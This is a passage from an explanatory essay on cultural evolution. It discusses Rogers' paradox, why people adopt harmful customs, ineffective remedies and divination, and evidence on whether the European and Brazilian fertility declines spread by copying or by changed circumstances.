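Rogers's list omits the restriction that each snerdwump learns in only one way. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* models a more complex environment in which individuals have limited cognitive resources and can combine copying with individual learning. In this model, social learning evolves and raises average fitness because learners specialize in what they learn for themselves. People do something similar in ordinary life, as when a potter experiments with glazes but copies how everyone else plants beans.

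Even mixing individual learning and copying at random can raise a population's fitness. Aoki and Feldman describe a model in which everyone learns individually with some probability and otherwise copies, without judging which is better. When they calculated a case in which the environment changes every second generation, long-run average fitness was higher than with individual learning alone. They could not say why this result differs from that for a population of pure copiers and pure individual learners. A likely reason is that mixing spreads risk. Growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage benefits if some of its members have up-to-date knowledge when the environment changes.

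### Who is left to copy

Aoki and Feldman reviewed eleven models. The paradox always occurs in two of them, sometimes occurs in four, and does not occur in two. The review does not settle the question for the other three. Aoki and Feldman also argue that the paradox is inherent in Rogers's method, because he found the equilibrium by setting the fitness of copiers equal to that of individual learners. His method could not reveal an equilibrium at which everyone copies.

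Rogers assumed that genetic evolution is so slow that culture reaches equilibrium before selection has any effect. If selection instead acts in every generation, people with the wrong behavior are more likely to die before anyone can copy them, so fitness affects who gets copied, which it did not in Rogers' model. In one such model, suppose individual learning reduces fitness by 30 percent, the wrong behavior reduces it by 50 percent, and correct knowledge goes out of date at a rate of 10 percent per generation. Copiers then take over completely, and average fitness is 0.9 instead of 0.7. The same happens whenever the rate at which knowledge goes out of date is lower than the fraction of fitness lost to individual learning.

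This resolution is fragile because it requires some old knowledge to stay useful through every change. If a change makes all existing behaviors wrong at once, a population of copiers has no way to recover, and the paradox returns. Aoki and Feldman also point out the oddity that the populations with the highest average fitness in these models have no individual learners, so their culture never produces anything new.

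Models provide less information about the remaining item on Rogers's list, a bias toward copying beneficial behaviors. The simulations in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* suggest why such a bias might help. In rapidly changing environments, individuals learned to give less weight to what others did and more to the payoffs others received. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* addresses a related paradox. Combining many people's opinions works well only while those opinions are independent, and copying makes them alike. In the model, a preference for original opinions keeps the group varied enough for copying to remain useful.

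*When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds another realistic feature to Rogers's model, a mixture of ages, and pure copying still does not raise the population's average fitness.

### When copying makes a population worse off

In Rogers's model, copiers do not lower the population's average fitness, but Rendell and colleagues found conditions in which they do. They simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, where each could copy only its eight neighbors and its offspring could replace only a neighbor. When learning individually greatly reduced an individual's fitness, copiers took over almost completely, and average fitness fell below that of a population without copying.

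This happened because copiers and individual learners compete only where they meet. A copier beside an individual learner gets current information without having to learn it alone, so it reproduces faster and its offspring replace the individual learner. Copiers farther from individual learners can copy only one another, and they miss changes in the environment. If a mutation produces an individual learner among them, its neighbors immediately copy what it discovers and outcompete it. When Rendell and colleagues made survival depend strongly on fitness, copiers still spread, and the population could die out.

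The harm depends more on where offspring settle than on whom they copy, since local copying did no such harm when offspring could settle anywhere on the grid. It also depends on copiers being unable to learn any other way. When critical and conditional learners could evolve too, pure copiers usually remained very rare, although they prevailed in some cases where individual learning carried a high fitness penalty and there were few ways to be badly wrong. The simulations show that selection can favor copying that harms a whole population, but they are weak evidence that it has done so in humans, who can usually do something besides copy.

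### Experiments with people

People do seem to switch between copying and learning for themselves. Kameda and Nakanishi tested their simulations in an experiment where participants faced a changing, uncertain environment. The results supported the claim that selective switching lets groups that copy do better than groups that don't. This is the most direct experimental test of the paradox, though it measured performance in a laboratory task, not reproduction.

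Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, studied when people copy others. Their 237 participants relied more on copying, especially of the majority, after moving to a new place than after their environment changed over time. This makes sense because longtime residents know the new place, whereas a change over time can make everyone's knowledge out of date. The experiment shows that people adjust their copying to circumstances, as most resolutions of the paradox require, but it did not test whether copying raises average fitness.

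Relying on a group can still make people slower to adjust when conditions change. *Conformity and Group Performance* describes an experiment by Lejarraga and colleagues in which groups of three made better decisions than the average individual while conditions were stable but recovered more slowly after a change. The groups decided jointly, so this is only indirect evidence about copying.

The best-supported resolutions of Rogers' paradox assume that learners can tell when a behavior has failed. That is reasonable for tools and food, since someone who copies a fishhook that catches nothing will soon try another. But a couple who copy a two-child norm get no comparable signal. They may be healthy, prosperous and admired, and any shortfall in descendants will show up only after two or three generations. Critical social learning could therefore make culture very beneficial on average while doing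 little to stop such a norm.

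## Why natural selection leaves people open to harmful beliefs

Selection should favor people who resist harmful customs, as El Mouden and colleagues argued, so one might expect such resistance to be common by now. Boyd and Richerson answer that selection could not have produced a mind that accepts useful customs and rejects only the harmful ones. Their argument has five steps:

1. Much useful culture is too complex for any one learner to check.
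2. A learning mechanism that works in many environments is usually less accurate in each of them than a mechanism specialized for that environment.
3. People live in too many environments, which change too quickly, for selection to have given them a specialized mechanism for each.
4. Since their general-purpose judgment is poor, people do better to take most of what their neighbors do on trust.
5. Some harmful customs therefore get in along with the useful ones.

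Their main example is the kayak. Inuit, Yupik and Aleut hunters used kayaks to get close to seals in rough, freezing water, and some of these boats weighed less than 15 kilograms. A builder has to choose the shape of the frame, how to join it, whether to add a keel, and which animal's skin to use. Ten such choices with three options each would allow 59,049 boats. A young Aleut can try one or two changes and compare the boats he sees, but a good day's hunting may depend more on the weather than on the hull, so he does best to build roughly what his father and cousins build. Over at least eighty generations, small improvements produced a boat that nobody could have designed alone.

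The sense of taste shows why a general-purpose filter makes mistakes. Many poisonous plants are bitter, so it makes sense to spit out bitter food. But some poisons are not bitter, and acorns are bitter but edible after leaching. A tongue that could identify every plant compound would make fewer mistakes, but it would need far more machinery than selection could favor.

### Beneficial on average

Trusting one's neighbors can be beneficial on average even if it is sometimes harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child encounters 90 useful customs, which each add 1 to fitness, and 10 harmful ones, which each subtract 2. A child who adopts them all gains 90 − 20 = 70. A more suspicious child rejects 8 of the harmful customs but mistakenly rejects 27 of the useful ones too, and gains only 63 − 4 = 59. Selection favors the trusting child, even though that child would be better off without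 the 10 harmful customs.

If each harmful custom subtracted 5, the suspicious child would do better, by 53 to 40. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, make the general point that the best level of credulity depends partly on how harmful it is to believe something false compared with rejecting something true. Boyd and Richerson's argument therefore implies that natural selection will leave people open to some harm, but not how much.

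The argument also seems weaker for family size than for kayaks. Only some people ever needed a kayak, but reproduction matters in every environment, so selection might have produced a specialized suspicion of any custom that reduces it. One reply is that the best number of children varies from place to place, and that more births do not always mean more grandchildren. Boyd and Richerson add that people are conservative about customs that are hard to try out and whose results are hard to observe, such as family organization. This reply is good when the choice is between two children and five, but weaker for lifelong celibacy, whose effect on the number of one's own children is obvious.

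### How conformity can protect a bad custom

Suppose a village has an old custom and a better new one. One learner in twenty can tell which is better and adopts it, and everyone else copies one randomly chosen adult. The new custom eventually takes over, because a few learners in each generation adopt it for being better and none adopt the old one for that reason.

Suppose instead that everyone else asks three random adults and does what most of them do. The new custom gets stuck at about 6 percent of the village. At that level, the chance that at least two of the three adults follow the custom is about 1 percent, so conformity removes followers as fast as good judgment adds them. To take over from a small start, the new custom needs more than one learner in nine to see that it is better. Learners may easily see that a new fishing net is better, but it is much harder to judge a custom whose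 results take two generations to appear.

This kind of conformity preserves whatever is already common, including a custom that was useful until conditions changed. It doesn't explain how a custom that never worked became common.

Following the majority is also less reliable when its members have copied each other. If nine of the ten villagers in the blowgun example had copied the tenth, asking all ten would be no better than asking one. In *Majority rules*, Mercier and Morin (2019) reviewed experiments and found that people sometimes allow for such copying and sometimes ignore it.

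Mercier and Morin also found no decisive evidence that people are conformist in the strict sense of following majorities *more* than in proportion to their size. Some social psychologists think minorities are the ones with disproportionate influence, and studies of American juries appear to support this view. If these psychologists are right, the trap in the example would not form. However, Mercier and Morin concentrated on people who were trying to be accurate. People also conform to be accepted, and that could keep a custom going even if many of its followers privately thought it useless.

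### Remedies that don't work

Medicine gives a learner little to go on, since patients often recover whatever they take. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modeled how remedies spread when sick people copy whatever they see others using and give up on treatments that seem to fail. In the simplest version, people fall ill once and use the remedy only while they are ill. The average number of converts that each user makes is then

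*c*/(*r* + *a* + *d*)

where *c* is the number of converts per year of illness, *r* is the rate of recovery, *a* is the rate at which users abandon the remedy, and *d* is the death rate. An effective remedy lowers *a*, which helps it spread, but it also raises *r*, which leaves less time for anyone to see it in use.

Suppose users make twelve converts per year of illness, and ignore deaths. With a useless remedy, the illness lasts two months on average (*r* = 6). If users abandon the remedy at a rate of 2 per year, each makes 12/(6 + 2) = 1.5 converts. With an effective remedy that halves the length of the illness and that nobody abandons, each user makes only 12/12 = 1 convert. With a harmful remedy that doubles the illness to four months, each makes 12/(3 + 4), or about 1.7, even if users abandon it twice as fast as the useless one.

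Effective remedies do better in the model if people keep using or recommending them after they recover, or if the illness recurs. Tanaka and colleagues therefore predict that remedies used only during illness will generally be less effective than remedies people also use when well. By the same reasoning, they expect useless ways of getting food to be rare, because hunger returns constantly and people quickly drop methods that don't relieve it.

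This depends on people being unable to tell which remedies are working for others. If they could, effective remedies would replace ineffective ones. Tanaka and colleagues support their model with examples such as eating a vulture to cure syphilis, but a list of strange remedies is weak evidence because it leaves out the ones that worked. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) mentions some of these, including the smallpox scabs that Yoruba healers in West Africa used to give people a mild infection and lasting immunity.

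De Barra and colleagues propose that bad remedies also survive because people who improve are more likely to talk about it. They compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial of the diet. After about six months, 93 percent of the reviewers reported losing at least 10 kilograms, compared with 27 percent of the trial's participants. Fake reviews are an unlikely explanation because the gap was similar throughout the sixteen years of reviews. Some of the gap may arise because people who stick to a diet are more likely to review it, but this would mislead readers too. In further experiments, people preferred a diet with typical Amazon reviews to one whose reviews matched the clinical results.

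A useless remedy is not necessarily genetically maladaptive. Where no better treatment exists, it may waste only a little time and food. It does more harm when it delays a treatment that works. Tanaka and colleagues report fears of such delays in Nigeria, where many people use traditional remedies for malaria.

### Why people keep consulting diviners

In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) studied divination among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples of southwest China. Villagers mostly consult diviners to find the cause of an illness or misfortune. They care whether the answers are accurate, and the Yi have a way to check them. One diviner reads the bubbles in a bowl of water and egg yolk to learn which animal the patient should sacrifice. If the patient has doubts, another diviner burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to see whether the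 sacrifice will work. When Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64 percent of the time, and only 9 percent said never.

To explain such confidence, Hong and Henrich simulated people who revise their beliefs about a practice sensibly as evidence comes in. The practice succeeds 10 percent of the time, as it might by chance. People who began with little expectation that it would work came to believe, on average, that it succeeds 11 percent of the time. Those who began with a strong expectation came to believe, on average, that it succeeds 34 percent of the time. The strong expectation persisted despite experience because each new generation started with it. People also overestimated the success rate when some failures went unreported.

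Watching what other people do can add to the error. If a cure is worth ten times the diviner's fee, it makes sense to pay whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. A neighbor who sees a patient pay can't tell whether the patient is sure the cure will work or merely desperate, and may take the visit as a sign of confidence. If the neighbor then visits the diviner too, that visit can mislead someone else.

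Other scholars have proposed that divination reduces anxiety or settles disputes, and Hong and Henrich accept that it often does. These benefits might outweigh the fees and sacrificed animals. The Yi and Wa cases are good evidence that ineffective practices can persist among people who want them to work, but weaker evidence that such practices reduce fitness. Many villagers now clearly prefer modern medicine because they can see that it works, although local doctors complain that some patients try traditional healing first and arrive dangerously late.

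### Are people really so credulous?

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues) argues that people could not have kept benefiting from communication without mental defenses against error and deceit. Experiments suggest that people are, if anything, too reluctant to learn from others. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) found 45 studies in which adults gave too little weight to what others knew, and only four in which they gave it too much. In a typical experiment, someone guesses the height of Mount Everest, sees another person's guess, and may then revise their own. If neither person knows more, the best revision is usually to move halfway toward the other guess. People in Japan, China and the West all move less than that.

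This is strong evidence against the idea that people believe whatever they hear, but it is less relevant to how children acquire customs. The adults in these experiments already had a guess or some evidence of their own, whereas a child learning how to build a boat or what a proper family looks like may have neither. Stubbornness could also make a harmful custom harder to change. Morin and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave too much weight to an opinion merely because the experimenters had falsely told them it was theirs. A woman who absorbed a two-child ideal at school might therefore discount later advice to have more children, just as a woman who grew up wanting six might discount advice to have fewer. Morin and colleagues also doubt that defenses against deceit explain their findings. In some experiments, people trusted deliberate advice more than behavior they observed,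 the opposite of what we would expect if they were guarding against deceit.

Hong and Henrich think that people can be vigilant and still adopt useless practices. One sensible defense against false claims is to believe people who make sacrifices for their stated beliefs, but someone who relies on this defense will also be persuaded by neighbors who pay for divination.

Another objection is that false beliefs rarely do much harm. Mercier and Altay (2022), in *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?*, argue that people hold most false cultural beliefs "reflectively", with little effect on what they do. They also point out that different cultures justify similar behavior with different false beliefs, which suggests that the behavior does not depend on the belief. This is a good reason not to infer a loss of fitness from what people say they believe. But people can also copy a harmful practice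 first and pick up the justification later, in which case cultural transmission still causes the harm.

### Irons's objections

William Irons, who had defended the argument from natural origins in 1979, reviewed Richerson and Boyd's 2005 book *Not by Genes Alone* in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution* (Irons 2009). He agreed that modern low fertility is maladaptive but thought that mismatch might explain it just as well as their theory. His side of the debate also expected evolved dispositions to fail in new environments, and sometimes in old ones, so finding a harmful custom would not by itself favor Richerson and Boyd. They would need to show that harmful customs were more numerous and had lasted longer than mismatch could explain.

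Belief in witchcraft is much older than modern contraception, and Richerson and Boyd had offered it as an example. They described the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed so many of their own people as supposed witches that they nearly died out. Irons accepted the case but noted that the Gebusi are one small group. Elsewhere, he argued, people may accuse rivals of witchcraft in order to harm them, which benefits the accuser's fitness. He also complained that in the two decades after 1985 hardly anyone had collected data specifically to test Richerson and Boyd's models.

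The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, because Boyd and Richerson accept that genes influence culture. They write that without a dislike of bitter tastes, and many similar preferences, culture would lose its usual advantages. Richerson and Boyd (2022), in *What Sort of Mind/Brain Is Compatible with Cultural Adaptation?*, say that such influences keep culture "generally on track of genetic fitness". If so, harmful customs should be most common where people have no evolved preference against them, as may be the case with small families.

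Boyd and Richerson's account would gain support if long-established customs were found to harm the people who follow them without benefiting their relatives, especially if such customs were most common where results are hard to see. Irons's view would gain support if accusers left more descendants than neighbors who accuse nobody, or if harmful customs mostly appeared when conditions changed. Mercier and Altay's view would gain support if people stopped acting on false beliefs as soon as doing so began to harm them. Modern small families do little to settle the matter on their own, because they are recent enough to be explained by mismatch and hard enough to evaluate to fit Boyd and Richerson's account too.

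## Whether the behavior is copied or triggered by circumstances

A couple who stop at two children may have learned from others that two is the proper number, or they may be responding to expensive housing and long schooling, as any couple in their position would. Neighbors usually share both circumstances and acquaintances, so either explanation could account for a whole town of small families. Irons suggests that mismatch could account for low modern fertility, which would require circumstances to be the main cause.

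In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides used a thought experiment to show that groups can differ without any copying. As Boyd and Richerson retell it, every jukebox in the world has the same large stock of records and a program that picks one according to local conditions. All the jukeboxes in Brazil play one tune, and all those in England play another. The jukeboxes in each country match because they share local conditions, though a visitor might think they had learned their tune from each other. A jukebox shipped from Brazil to England would switch to the English tune on arrival.

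Tooby and Cosmides called differences of this kind evoked culture. Nettle (2009), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, compares them to the colors of certain grasshoppers, which grow up dark on burnt ground and green on grass. The offspring of dark parents turn green if they are moved to grass. Natural selection has given these grasshoppers the capacity for both colors, and their surroundings determine which one appears. Transmitted culture, by contrast, consists of differences caused by people learning different things from others. Carpet designs are a clear example, since natural selection can't have built every possible design into the mind.

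If small families are an evoked response, culture is not their source, and couples would have stopped at two even if nobody had ever mentioned family size to them. The response might still lower their genetic fitness. Nettle notes that an evoked response can evolve only if a species has repeatedly met each set of conditions and the same behavior has repeatedly worked best in it. The timing of a woman's first birth may meet this requirement, but salaried careers and secondary schools are too new to have shaped such a response. If people react to them in a way that leaves fewer descendants, that would be a case of mismatch. But Colleran found almost no theoretical work that applies mismatch to fertility decline, so it is hard to say which modern conditions should lower births, or by how much.

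### Where the predictions differ

The explanations can be told apart only where people's circumstances and their social contacts diverge.

| Situation | If circumstances trigger small families | If people copy small families |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors with the same economy but different languages | Births fall at about the same time on both sides | Births fall first among people who can talk to those who already have small families |
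| Immigrants' children | They have as many children as other locals with similar incomes and schooling | Their family sizes still partly resemble those of their parents' country |
| People who start to receive new media | Nothing changes unless the media alter their living conditions | Their families become more like the ones they see or read about |

### Language borders in Europe

The largest body of evidence on neighbors comes from the European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale and his colleagues carried out at Princeton in the 1960s and 1970s. Coale and Susan Watkins summarized its findings in a 1986 book. The project measured fertility within marriage by dividing the number of births to married women by the number they would have had at the rates of the Hutterites, a religious group that does not limit births. It dated the start of each region's decline to the point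 when this ratio had first fallen by 10 percent. Its leaders concluded that industrialization and rising incomes could not explain the decline, and that the new behavior had spread from France, mostly between places that shared a culture or language.

*Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) describes a study by the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe, who matched 70 French-speaking villages in Belgium with nearby Dutch-speaking villages that had similar economies. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and about 20 years earlier on average. People on the two sides of the language border seldom married each other. The paper reports a similar pattern within France. French fertility had fallen permanently to low levels before 1830, but in two départements of Brittany, where the traditional language was far from standard French, fertility did not fall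 by 10 percent until 1905.

Some pairs of cities also differed greatly in timing despite having similar literacy rates in 1880:

| City | Traditional language | Literacy in 1880 | Start of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liège | French | 59% | 1875 |
| Bruges | Dutch | 61% | 1905 |
| Barcelona | Catalan | 43% | 1865 |
| Bilbao | Basque | 46% | 1925 |

The cities are weaker evidence than the villages because their economies differed despite similar literacy. Liège, unlike Bruges, was a center of coal and steel.

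Spolaore and Wacziarg tested the pattern across Europe, using the project's data on 775 regions in 25 countries. They measured how far each region's traditional language was from Parisian French on the family tree of languages. Italian, for instance, shares four of the ten branches that lead to French, so its distance is six. Fertility fell earlier in regions whose languages were closer to French. This held after they accounted for traditional family types, distance from coal deposits and linguistic distance from English. Distance from English might have mattered if small families had spread from England with the Industrial Revolution.

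They also found that regions with more education, more city-dwellers and fewer infant deaths had lower fertility, so circumstances mattered too. Language differences only delayed the decline, since even the regions linguistically farthest from French eventually adopted small families. Information or norms that spread slowly would produce this pattern, but a permanent difference in what people wanted would not.

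The history of contraception also counts against the simplest version of mismatch, in which modern devices separate sex from having children. Most of the European fertility decline came before such devices were widely available. Couples relied on withdrawal and abstinence, and people had known about withdrawal since biblical times. Spolaore and Wacziarg can't say whether couples near France learned new facts about these methods or stopped seeing them as shameful. Either way, people would have been learning from each other.

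### What the Princeton project may have missed

The project's conclusion that economic conditions mattered little is less secure than its finding about language. *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition* (Brown and Guinnane, 2003) showed that the project's method could hide economic effects. The project compared averages for large administrative areas, and the typical Prussian province had more than 900,000 people. One Bavarian province included both Munich and some of Germany's most agricultural land, so its average described neither the city nor the countryside well.

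Provincial averages hide some influences on fertility more than others. In Prussia in 1880, differences between provinces accounted for 69 percent of the variation among small districts in the share of Catholics, but only 25 percent of the variation in the share of city-dwellers. In Bavaria, the figures were 67 percent and less than 1 percent. A researcher who has only provincial averages therefore loses much more information about cities than about religion, and could easily find that culture affects fertility and urban life doesn't, even if both do. Studies of 407 Prussian districts and 138 Bavarian ones found a clear role for economic and social conditions.

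Brown and Guinnane's other criticism is that many of the project's analyses compared different places at a single date rather than tracking changes over time. If couples adapt to their circumstances, fertility should fall where circumstances change. Comparisons at a single date could obscure this effect because places already differed in other ways, such as how long mothers breastfed. They stress that they demonstrated these problems only for Germany and did not show that the project's other national studies were wrong.

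The dates are also uncertain. Guinnane, Okun and Trussell, in *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?*, argue that the project's index can miss the beginning of a decline. If a tenth of couples halve their number of births, the regional total falls by only 5 percent, which is too little to count as a start. Many regions that seem to have changed at the same time may have begun at different times.

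These criticisms weaken the claim that economic conditions were unimportant more than the claim that language mattered. Lesthaeghe compared villages, not provinces. Spolaore and Wacziarg do rely on the project's fertility data, so their dates are uncertain too, but random dating errors would tend to make a link with language look weaker rather than create one. The errors would produce a false link only if the index missed early declines more often in regions whose languages were further from French.

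### Immigrants' children

Immigrants' children can help show whether behavior is copied or triggered by circumstances, because they live with the prices, schools and laws of the new country but grow up with parents who learned their norms elsewhere. In a 2009 study, the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 United States census to examine US-born women aged 30 to 40 with immigrant parents. Women whose parents came from countries with higher past fertility tended to have more children. Fernández and Fogli argued that unmeasured differences in skills and education were unlikely to explain this.

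The result is hard to reconcile with a pure jukebox model, but a more complicated version might fit. Growing up with many siblings may itself be a cue that triggers a desire for a large family. Parents also pass on genes, which may affect how many children people want.

Even if the women learned their norms, the study is mainly evidence of learning within families and immigrant communities. As the toy model showed, learning from parents alone cannot spread a small-family norm, so the study is better evidence that norms can outlast the circumstances that produced them than that norms can spread despite lowering genetic fitness. Colleran notes that migrants can adapt some values within a single generation, but thinks more research is needed on whether these include norms about having children.

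### Soap operas in Brazil

Television can change what people learn without changing whom they live among. In Brazil, the network Globo had an effective monopoly on producing soap operas, or *novelas*, and its signal reached different areas in different years. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used these differences to estimate Globo's effect on births, comparing changes in fertility between areas that had the signal and areas that did not yet have it. In a 2008 version of the study, which used census data from 1970 to 1991, La Ferrara and colleagues noted that the families in the soap operas were much smaller than real Brazilian families.

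Women in areas that received Globo had significantly lower fertility. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in their middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than started later. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the result arose because Globo chose to expand into places where births were already about to fall.

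Television could also reduce births for reasons unrelated to what viewers learn about families. It might occupy couples' evenings, or its advertisements might make them want to spend money on things other than children. But La Ferrara and colleagues found evidence, in the names parents gave their children and in the content of the programs, that the soap operas themselves had influenced viewers.

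The soap opera study is more relevant to the dual inheritance argument than the immigrant study, because viewers learned from people who were not their parents, and a program's reach did not depend on how many children its writers and actors had. But the study does not explain why Brazilian fertility started to fall or why the soap operas showed small families.

Print may have had a similar effect a century earlier. In 1877 Britain put Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh on trial for selling a cheap handbook on contraception. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite research by Beach and Hanlon that links publicity about the trial to falling fertility in English-speaking countries, including in regions with very different economies. The trial was mostly about whether couples should be allowed to choose their family size, rather than about particular methods.

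### Why most cases are mixed

Tooby and Cosmides called the jukebox unrealistically extreme and never claimed that all culture works like it. Nettle and Heintz go further in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, writing that "Culture is always evoked, but also always epidemiological". By "epidemiological" they mean that culture always involves some chain of learning between people. A child learns Swahili because the people nearby speak it, using an evolved capacity for language that every child has.

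Circumstances can also trigger copying itself. Nettle expects people to copy most when learning for themselves is difficult or dangerous, and food taboos fit this pattern. They mostly concern meat, which can carry serious infections, whereas lasting taboos on fruit are rare. People learn specific taboos from others, but evolved dispositions seem to influence which foods they learn taboos about. By the same reasoning, people should copy others a good deal when it comes to family size.

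Circumstances also affect which ideas people find attractive. Nettle and Heintz imagine a food shortage that makes everyone more interested in ways of preserving food. The shortage triggers the interest, but people still learn the methods, such as smoking fish, from each other. A fall in child deaths might likewise make parents receptive to a small-family norm they would previously have ignored.

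Other people are also part of the circumstances. Chairs in Japan are lower than in Europe, so people there sit closer to the ground without learning this from anyone. If most families in a town have two children, builders may put up mostly two-bedroom apartments, and a couple who want five may give up the idea without adopting the norm. They are responding to housing costs that exist partly because of what their neighbors believe.

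Spolaore and Wacziarg's model shows how incentives and norms can depend on each other. A couple choose their number of children, *f*, to maximize

*bf* − (*c*/2)*f*² − *σ*(*f*<sub>n</sub> − *f*)

Here *b* is the benefit of each child, *c* determines how quickly costs rise with family size, and *f*<sub>n</sub> is the number of children parents would have without limiting births. The penalty for each birth they avoid is *σ*, which may reflect disapproval or lack of knowledge. The best number of children is the smaller of (*b* + *σ*)/*c* and *f*<sub>n</sub>.

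Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 1 and *f*<sub>n</sub> is 6. With *b* = 5 and *σ* = 4, the couple have six children. They still have six if only *b* falls to 2, because children become less beneficial, or if only *σ* falls to 1, because disapproval fades. If both changes happen, they have three. There is no good answer here to what share of the decline is due to culture, because neither change would have had any effect without the other. We can still say that norms were a cause, since fertility would not have fallen if *σ* had stayed at 4.

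Negative results are difficult to interpret. Colleran describes populations where few people use contraception and its users are not clustered among friends. This pattern could mean that people don't learn about contraception from each other, or that they conform strongly to an older norm against it. Schooling is ambiguous too, because it both raises the cost of having children and exposes people to new ideas and acquaintances.

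### A hard case: the ideal body

Ideals of beauty vary with the food supply, even though they seem to be transmitted culturally, through films and friends. Nettle reports that people who are prone to food shortages tend to prefer larger bodies in a mate, whereas affluent Western populations prefer thinner ones. He suggests that the food supply evokes these preferences. Body fat helps people survive a shortage but is a burden when food is always plentiful, so natural selection might have favored a preference that changes with conditions.

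Within Western societies, the poorest groups also prefer larger bodies than richer groups do, as Nettle's explanation predicts. This doesn't rule out copying, because rich and poor people tend to have different friends. A 2005 experiment by Nelson and Morrison separates the explanations better. Male students preferred heavier bodies when they were hungry than after they had eaten, and also when the researchers made them feel short of money. People's friends and culture don't change in the time it takes to eat a meal, so circumstances alone can shift the ideal.

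However, the experiment does not show that circumstances explain most of the difference between societies. A change that a meal can reverse may be small compared with the gap between rich and poor countries, and films might widen or narrow that gap. A better test would track body preferences in a village that gets television while food is still scarce. If the villagers came to prefer thinner bodies while still going hungry, they would probably be copying what they saw. If their preferences changed only when the food supply improved, Nettle's explanation would be more plausible.

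The evidence on family size is almost the reverse. The Brazilian study suggests that what people watch can reduce births, but researchers cannot briefly make couples feel rich or poor and then measure the effect on how many children they have.

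## Small families and the imitation of educated elites

Richerson and Boyd think couples learn to want small families from people with prestigious careers, who have few children partly because of what it takes to get such a career. Their explanation requires that people copy those they admire even in ways unrelated to why they admire them.

### Why copying respected people can pay

Suppose one farmer in five stores grain by a better method, which gives a good year 60 percent of the time, while the usual method gives one 30 percent of the time. A beginner who copies a random farmer has a 20 percent chance of picking up the better method. But one-third of the farmers who have just had a good year use it, so a beginner who knows nothing about storing grain can raise that chance to 33 percent by copying one of them.

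Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue in *The evolution of prestige* that natural selection favored learners who compared people in this way and copied the most successful. Learners also needed time with the people they had chosen, and Henrich and Gil-White think this is why people flatter and defer to those they want to learn from. A skilled hunter, for example, is more likely to put up with a respectful apprentice. A newcomer can then copy the person everyone else defers to, without comparing everyone's results.

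Copying people whom others already defer to is only as reliable as those others' judgment. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, distinguish copying successful people from copying those whom many others have already copied. In their model, copying the successful has much the same effect as natural selection. But when most people learn from a few, as Colleran notes, chance has more influence on what spreads, because the outcome depends on which habits those few happen to have. Experiments in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* suggest that people do give prestige this much weight. According to the researchers' model, participants were sensitive enough to prestige to make influence very unequal.

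Learners may defer to prestigious people on subjects those people know nothing about. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes Richerson and Boyd's book on an experiment in which people gave their views on student activism after hearing an expert's opinion. They were as likely to adopt the opinion of an expert on the Ming dynasty as that of an expert on activism.

Copying irrelevant habits usually does little harm. A habit unrelated to success is about as common among successful people as among everyone else, so copying the successful doesn't make it more common. Copying is dangerous when a habit helps people succeed but leaves them with fewer descendants. Suppose 10 percent of adults want small families, and that this makes them three times as likely as other people to enter a profession. Then 25 percent of professionals want small families, and a pupil who copies a professional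 is two and a half times as likely to acquire the small-family ideal as one who copies a random adult.

### From careers to small families

In the passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, Richerson and Boyd apply the dual inheritance argument to managers, politicians and other professionals. Many people compete for these jobs because they bring high pay and status, and those who delay marriage and children to study and advance their careers have an advantage. The winners then use their influence to spread the values that helped them succeed, and family size falls.

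A teacher who trained through most of her twenties might have two children in her thirties. A pupil who admires her might leave school at sixteen to work in a shop and also have two children. The teacher had fewer children because of her career, but the pupil has a small family without such a career. The theory depends on there being many people like the pupil, because if only professionals had small families, the demands of their work could explain it without any copying.

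A teacher can influence pupils' family size without saying anything about families. Colleran points out that being visible is enough, and that any preference that results in fewer children may spread this way. For example, a pupil might copy a teacher's preference for long schooling and find at thirty-five that she has time for only two children.

Richerson and Boyd also think prestige can lead to a runaway process like the one that may have produced the peacock's tail. If people learn both to pursue a long education and to admire it, each increase in schooling raises the amount needed to impress others. The competition could then continue after more schooling stopped being useful.

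### How schooling could help the norm spread

*Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2004 model by Ihara and Feldman and develops a related one. In the 2004 model, parents pass a preference for high or low education to their children. As average education rises, children learn more from other adults, such as teachers, and less from their parents. People with few children are overrepresented among these adults because they have more time and money to pursue influential positions.

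Ihara and Feldman found that even a slight overrepresentation could make small families spread, provided that education greatly increased learning from non-parents. In the earlier toy model, suppose followers of a small-family norm have 30 percent fewer children and are 30 percent more likely to be copied by other people's children. When parents supply 80 percent of what children learn about family size, the norm loses 18 percent of its followers per generation. When schooling reduces the parents' share to 40 percent, the norm grows by 6 percent. If followers are only 5 percent more likely to be copied, the parents' share has to fall below about 14 percent for the norm to spread.

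Denton and colleagues replace teachers with peers and add conformity. When few people accept contraception, and children of couples who disagree about it are equally likely to take after either parent, acceptance spreads if

(1 − *f*/2)[1 + *h*(1 + *γp*)(1 − *ψ*)] > 1

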